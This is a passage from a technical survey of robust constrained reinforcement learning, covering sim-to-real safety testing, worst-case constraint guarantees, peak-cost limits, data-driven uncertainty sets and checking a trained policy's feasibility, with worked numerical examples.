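Another approach is to check whether one policy is safe on one system, without using an uncertainty set. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, assume that a safe baseline policy already runs on that system. Their method, Dejavu, uses the baseline's data to estimate the cost of a candidate policy trained in simulation before the candidate takes any real actions.

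Dejavu weights the cost at each step by the probability that the candidate policy would have taken all the actions so far, divided by the probability that the baseline policy would have. The transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, so Dejavu needs no model of the system. From the weighted costs, it computes an upper confidence bound that stays valid however often the engineers check it, and deploys the candidate only once this bound is below the limit. A bad simulator produces candidates that need more data to pass or never pass, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. Dejavu also divides the permitted error probability among successive tests, which limits the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, to 10% in the experiments.

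The weights limit how much the candidate can differ from the baseline. If it takes some action twice as often as the baseline, ten such actions in a row give a weight of 1,024, and a few runs then dominate the estimate. The method caps the weights, but the proof assumes that the cap never takes effect. If the cap does take effect, the estimated cost is too low, and a candidate that violates the constraint can appear to satisfy it.

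Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs for each. They used pairs of simulators, in which one stood in for the real system and the other was deliberately optimistic. Dejavu stayed within its permitted error rate and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR was also safe, but its penalty needed tuning for each environment. An older statistical test was safe but allowed hardly any improvement. Constrained policy optimisation, trained directly on the simulator that stood in for the real system, earned the most reward but often broke the limit.

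The guarantee covers only the system that produced the data, and only while that system's dynamics stay fixed. If a joint wears down after the test, the guarantee no longer holds. A robustly feasible policy still stays within its limit, as long as the dynamics with the worn joint are in the uncertainty set.

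## What a worst-case constraint guarantee delivers

A statistical test like Dejavu's certifies one policy on one system, whereas a solution of an RCMDP comes with a promise about every model in the uncertainty set. Wang and colleagues state this promise for a policy that is exactly feasible. With an allowance ε for the algorithm's error, it becomes

if P* is in 𝒫, then U(π, P*) ≥ b − ε,

where P* is the true model. The promise concerns an average over runs, it lapses if the true model lies outside the set, and for some algorithms ε is too large for the promise to mean anything. (All numbers for the two-state example in this section are again new calculations.)

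### Averages and single runs

In the two-state example, the optimal robust policy x = 8/19 has an expected utility of exactly 0.1 when p = 0.75. But about 72% of its runs produce less than 0.1, because a run reaches 0.1 only if it visits s1 within the first three steps. Even at p = 0.25, where the expected utility is 0.273, 32% of runs produce less than 0.1.

A limit on expected cost gives some protection against rare failures. Suppose a fall costs 1, everything else costs nothing, and the worst-case expected discounted cost is at most d. A run with a fall in the first T steps has a discounted cost of at least γᵀ, so the probability of such a run is at most d/γᵀ under every model in the set. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the chance of a fall in the first 100 steps is at most 2.7%. For the first 500 steps, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, because discounting gives late falls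 almost no weight.

Memory can sometimes let a policy meet a requirement in every run instead of only on average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives a three-step example with a required utility of 1. The process first passes through one of two states, each with a probability of about one half. One state gives a reward of 1 and the other a utility of 1. In the last state, the policy chooses between a unit of reward and a unit of utility. A policy that remembers the earlier state can choose whichever it has not yet received, so every run yields exactly 1 of each, whatever the probabilities are. A policy without memory must choose utility often enough to meet the requirement under the worst-case probabilities. If the adversary can shift the probabilities from 0.5 to anything between 0.4 and 0.6, such a policy guarantees a reward of only 0.8,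 and some of its runs still produce no utility.

Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration, therefore adds the remaining budget (the threshold minus the utility collected so far) to the state. At every step it maximises worst-case reward on condition that the worst-case future utility covers this budget, wherever some policy can achieve that. Ganguly and Ghosh treat this as equivalent to the original problem, but it is stricter. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a state where collecting utility sacrifices little reward or to one where it sacrifices a lot. In an RCMDP, the policy can collect extra utility in the first state and none in the second, while the stepwise condition requires enough in both. A designer may want this stronger protection, but it can reduce reward.

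### Robust limits on peak cost

A sum of costs may be the wrong quantity to limit if a single severe violation is catastrophic. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the highest cost along a trajectory instead. In the strictest version of their problem, no state that the policy can reach may cost more than the limit b. Because this is difficult to evaluate and can be very pessimistic, they work with a peak value that satisfies

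V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ (1 − γ) c(s) + γ max{ c(s), E V(s′) } ],

where the expectation is over the next state after action a. The robust problem maximises worst-case reward on condition that V is at most b for every starting state and every model in the set.

This constraint is weaker than its name suggests. A first cost of 1 after k steps counts as only γᵏ at the start, or about 0.37 for γ = 0.99 and k = 100. Setting γ = 1, as the researchers suggest for episodes of fixed length, removes this effect. But the formula also averages over next states before it takes the maximum, so a 10% chance of a cost of 10 counts as 1. The peak value equals the true peak only when the system and the policy are deterministic and γ = 1.

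Peak-cost problems can have a duality gap even with one known model and a strictly feasible policy. In one published example with γ = 0.9, one action gives a reward of 4 at no cost and ends the process, while the other gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and lets the process continue. With a limit of 0.4, the best stationary policy ends the process with probability 0.2 at each step and has a return of 25.7, but the dual optimum is 64.8. (The published proof gives the multiplier the wrong sign, which does not affect these two values.) A policy can also meet the constraint while most of its runs exceed the limit. Under the optimal policy here, 80% of runs start with the costly action, so their peak cost is 0.5.

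Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoid the dual by minimising the larger of two terms, as RNPG does. The first term is the worst-case negative reward divided by a constant β, and the second is the worst-case peak value minus the limit b. They prove that if β is at least 1/(ε(1 − γ)), an exact minimiser earns at least as much as the best feasible policy and exceeds the limit by at most ε. They leave the convergence of the training algorithm to future work.

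They tested the method, RP-CRL, on two simulated tasks with random changes in gravity:

- **Pole on a cart.** The cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre. Outside this range the cost was its distance from the centre, and ending the episode early cost 10. The limit was 2. In tests with stronger gravity changes than in training, RP-CRL had a peak cost of zero. The same objective without perturbed training also stayed under the limit, but a primal-dual method did not.
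- **HalfCheetah.** The cost was the amount by which the largest joint torque exceeded 0.5, with a limit of 0.1. RP-CRL stayed below the limit under perturbed gravity and earned the highest return of the four methods, although it had earned less than the non-robust peak-cost methods during training.

The theorem contributes little to the first result, because the researchers used β = 25, which at γ = 0.99 would allow an excess of 4, twice the limit. In the second task, gravity changed less in the test than in training. The torque also depends directly on the policy's action, so a change in gravity affects the cost only indirectly.

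### Building the set from data

Whether the set contains the true model depends on how the set is chosen. Ganguly and Ghosh assume that the designer knows the set's radius but must estimate the nominal model from simulator samples. For sets based on total variation, chi-squared or KL distance, they prove that on the order of SAH⁵/ε² samples suffice to keep both the reward shortfall and the worst-case constraint violation to at most ε with high probability, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps per episode. More samples locate the centre of the set more precisely, but they do not help determine whether the radius is large enough to include the real system.

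If the data come from the real system, the radius can account for the sampling error itself. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe the standard construction, which yields the radius that Bossens used in his comparison:

1. For each state-action pair, take the observed frequencies of next states in n transitions as the nominal distribution.
2. The 1-norm distance between these frequencies and the true distribution is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. There are 2^S groups. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large error for each, so the distance exceeds ψ with probability at most 2^S exp(−nψ²/2).
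3. Divide the permitted error probability δ equally among the SA pairs and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = √((2/n) ln(2^S · S · A/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the balls contain their true distributions, so the product set contains P*. The robust value of every policy is then a lower bound on its true value. In an RCMDP, these bounds hold simultaneously for the reward and all the utilities, because they depend on the same event. They also hold for a policy that an algorithm chose using the data.

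The probability 1 − δ is over the datasets that could have been collected. If many engineers each collected their own data from the same system, at most a share δ of them would get an uncertainty set that excludes the true model. 1 − δ is not the share of runs that are safe, because an engineer whose set excludes the true model may deploy a policy whose expected utility is below the threshold for as long as it operates. In the Bayesian version, the data are fixed and the true model is random, so 1 − δ is the posterior probability that the set contains the true model. Both versions assume that the system does not change after data collection.

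The two-state example has one unknown probability, p. If a1 fails in 15 of 30 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval for p from 0.252 to 0.748, almost exactly the range used throughout. Larger problems need far more data. With 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, a radius of 0.1 requires about 15,700 observations of each state-action pair, or 6.3 million in total, and a radius of 0.01 requires a hundred times as many.

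### Why confidence sets are too cautious

Petrik and Russell tested how often the lower bounds fail. In a problem with a single transition to one of five states, they generated 200 data sets of each size and aimed for 95% confidence. A bound no more conservative than 95% confidence requires would have failed about 5% of the time. The bounds from Hoeffding sets and Bayesian credible sets never failed.

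A confidence region is built to give a valid bound for every policy and every possible value function at once, although the designer needs one only for the policy she deploys. The RSVF method instead builds sets around particular value functions. It solves the robust problem, adds the resulting value function to a list, rebuilds the smallest sets that are pessimistic enough for every function on the list, and repeats this until the bound for the current solution is valid. These sets need not contain the true model. In the single-transition problem, the RSVF bound failed at the intended rate of 5%. For an RCMDP, the list would have to include the value functions for the reward and for each utility, since a set that is pessimistic enough for one may not be for another.

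On complete MDPs even RSVF's bounds never failed, and Petrik and Russell suggest that sets without rectangularity might be less cautious. A rectangular adversary makes every estimate wrong in the harmful direction at once, whereas real sampling errors for different state-action pairs are independent and partly cancel. If 100 pairs matter equally, their combined error is typically about 10 times a single error, but the adversary can make it 100 times a single error.

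Designers can reduce the pessimism without giving up rectangularity. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) adjusts the shape of the ambiguity sets to maximise the guaranteed return at a given confidence level. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) reports that when each component of the state depends on only a few others, using this structure makes learning robust policies much more sample-efficient.

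### A true model outside the set

Suppose the true model P* is not in the set, but the set contains a model P whose next-state distributions are all within total-variation distance c of the true ones. For a fixed policy and utilities between 0 and 1, let v and v* be the values under P and P*. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

v(s) − v*(s) = γ Σₐ π(a | s) [ Σₛ′ (P − P*)(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + Σₛ′ P*(s′ | s, a) (v(s′) − v*(s′)) ].

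The first sum is at most c/(1 − γ), because moving a probability of c between next states changes the expected value by at most c times the largest possible value. The second sum is at most D, the largest difference between v and v* in any state. So D ≤ γc/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore

D ≤ γc/(1 − γ)².

This result is known as the simulation lemma. At γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the bound is 99, nearly as large as the maximum possible value of 100. The conversion in the first section turned a cost budget of 10 into a utility threshold of 90, so the policy's guaranteed utility would be 90 − 99 = −9, which is vacuous.

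The bound is loose because it lets the two processes drift apart by the full amount c at every step, even after they have nothing left in common. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two state distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − c)ᵗ, which leads to

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − c)).

No smaller bound holds in general. In the worst case, the process stays forever in a state that yields 1 per step under one model, while under the other it moves with probability c at each step to a state that yields nothing.

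| Distance c from the nearest model in the set | Simulation lemma, γ = 0.99 | Lobel and Parr's bound, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

With the better bound, a distance of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed utility from 90 to about 40, so a policy with a cost budget of 10 could have an expected cost of almost 60.

A particular policy usually loses much less than the bounds allow. If p is really 0.8 in the two-state example, the true model is 0.05 away from the set. The guaranteed utility of the policy x = 8/19 falls from 0.1 to 0 under the simulation lemma and to 0.005 under the tight bound, but the actual utility is 0.081. If a designer suspects that the set is too small, enlarging it and recomputing the robust value is therefore better than relying on either bound.

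### Tightening the threshold

If an algorithm may miss the threshold by up to ε, the designer can give it the threshold b + ε, and the policy it returns will meet b. In the two-state example with ε = 0.01, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.11, and the best guaranteed reward falls from 1.727 to 1.703.

Tightening the constraint by ε works only if some policy has a worst-case utility of at least b + ε. No policy in the example guarantees more than 2/9, so ε can be at most 0.122. Ma and colleagues' bound for RRPO leaves a tolerance above 3 in this example, which exceeds that limit, so tightening cannot help.

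For CMDPs with an unknown model but no uncertainty set, researchers distinguish relaxed feasibility, which allows a violation of ε, from strict feasibility, which allows none. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that learning under relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a rate for relaxed feasibility that does not depend polynomially on the Slater margin.

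The margin ζ matters for strict feasibility because it determines how much reward can be lost by tightening the constraint. If the trade-off curve is concave, raising the threshold by ε lowers the optimal reward by at most ε/(ζ(1 − γ)). With half the margin, the algorithm has to halve ε to keep the same bound on the loss, which takes about four times as many samples. The concavity argument holds for CMDPs. In an RCMDP, it holds for mixture policies but not for stationary policies.

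### When no policy is feasible

A task can be possible on the real system even if its RCMDP is infeasible. With a threshold of 0.3, no policy in the two-state example is robustly feasible, although always taking a1 would yield 0.4 if p were 0.5. More data may make the RCMDP feasible. If half of all trials fail, the highest utility that a policy can guarantee with 95% confidence rises from 0.224 after 30 trials to 0.348 after 300.

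An algorithm may not report that a problem is infeasible. In RPD, the multiplier rises to its cap and stays there, while the switching rule keeps taking utility steps and never returns to improving the reward. Both behaviors can look like slow training. With one constraint and an (s,a)-rectangular set, the designer can avoid this by checking feasibility before training, but with many constraints that check is NP-hard.

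If the problem is infeasible, the designer can collect more data, justify a smaller uncertainty set, lower the threshold or add safer actions. Petrik and Russell mention that the designer can also keep the existing policy when a new policy's guaranteed return is low. Shrinking the uncertainty set only to make the problem feasible defeats the set's purpose, because the guarantee no longer covers the models that made the problem infeasible.

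### The price of robustness

If p is 0.5, the robust policy x = 8/19 earns a reward of about 1.810, which is 0.090, or just under 5%, less than the 1.9 earned by the policy that is optimal for that p. However, the utility of that optimal policy drops to about 0.051 if p is 0.75.

In exchange, the robust policy's utility at p = 0.5 is 0.190, nearly twice the requirement. This surplus matters only if the designer values utility above the requirement. A designer who knew p could always achieve 1.9. The robust policy matches that at p = 0.75 but falls 0.173 short at p = 0.25, so the shortfall is largest when the system is more favourable to the constraint than feared.

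Data reduce the price. The next table assumes that a1 failed in half of all trials and uses 95% confidence intervals.

| Trials of a1 | Interval for p | Robust x | Guaranteed reward | Reward if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.252 to 0.748 | 0.418 | 1.730 | 1.811 |
| 300 | 0.422 to 0.578 | 0.250 | 1.865 | 1.882 |
| 3,000 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.222 | 1.890 | 1.895 |

The first 300 trials remove most of the cost, and the next 2,700 remove little more. An engineer can make the same comparison before deciding whether to run more experiments.

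### Checking a policy after training

If the uncertainty set is rectangular, the designer can check a policy without trusting the algorithm that produced it. She uses robust Bellman backups to compute the policy's worst-case utility separately for each constraint. This check requires neither strong duality nor convergence of the training algorithm, so it also works for policies from heuristic methods, algorithms with faulty proofs, or training on the nominal model alone.

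She can also stop the backups early. If utilities are non-negative and the first guess is zero everywhere, the estimates never fall between backups and never exceed the robust value, so she knows the policy is feasible as soon as the estimate for the starting state reaches the threshold. For the policy x = 0.45 in the two-state example, the estimates for s0 are 0, 0.056, 0.081, 0.094 and 0.1002, so five backups prove that it meets the threshold of 0.1. For x = 8/19, whose robust utility is exactly 0.1, the estimates approach the threshold but never reach it. Training with a slightly higher threshold makes the final check easier.

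After n backups, the estimate is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) too low. At γ = 0.99, 917 backups bring this error below 0.01. If the robust utility is too low to meet the constraint, the backups also yield a model under which the policy fails, which engineers can simulate to see what goes wrong.

A designer who builds a confidence region from data can check any number of policies against it without weakening the confidence level, because the guarantee holds for all policies at once. The smaller sets that RSVF builds lack this advantage because each is valid only for certain value functions.

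A policy can pass the check and still earn a low reward. The designer can compare the policy's robust reward with an upper bound on what any policy could guarantee, such as the dual optimum with a shared adversary. In the two-state example this bound is 1.9, so a designer who has found the policy x = 8/19 knows from the bound that its robust reward is at most 0.173 below the optimum. The policy is in fact already optimal among stationary policies.

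The check is exact only for policies and models that fit in a table. If the uncertainty set is not rectangular, the policy can be evaluated over a larger rectangular set that contains it. A pass is then still valid, but a failure may be due only to the extra models. For a neural-network policy with continuous states, backups require a discretised or approximate model, and the result holds for the real system only if the uncertainty set also accounts for that approximation.
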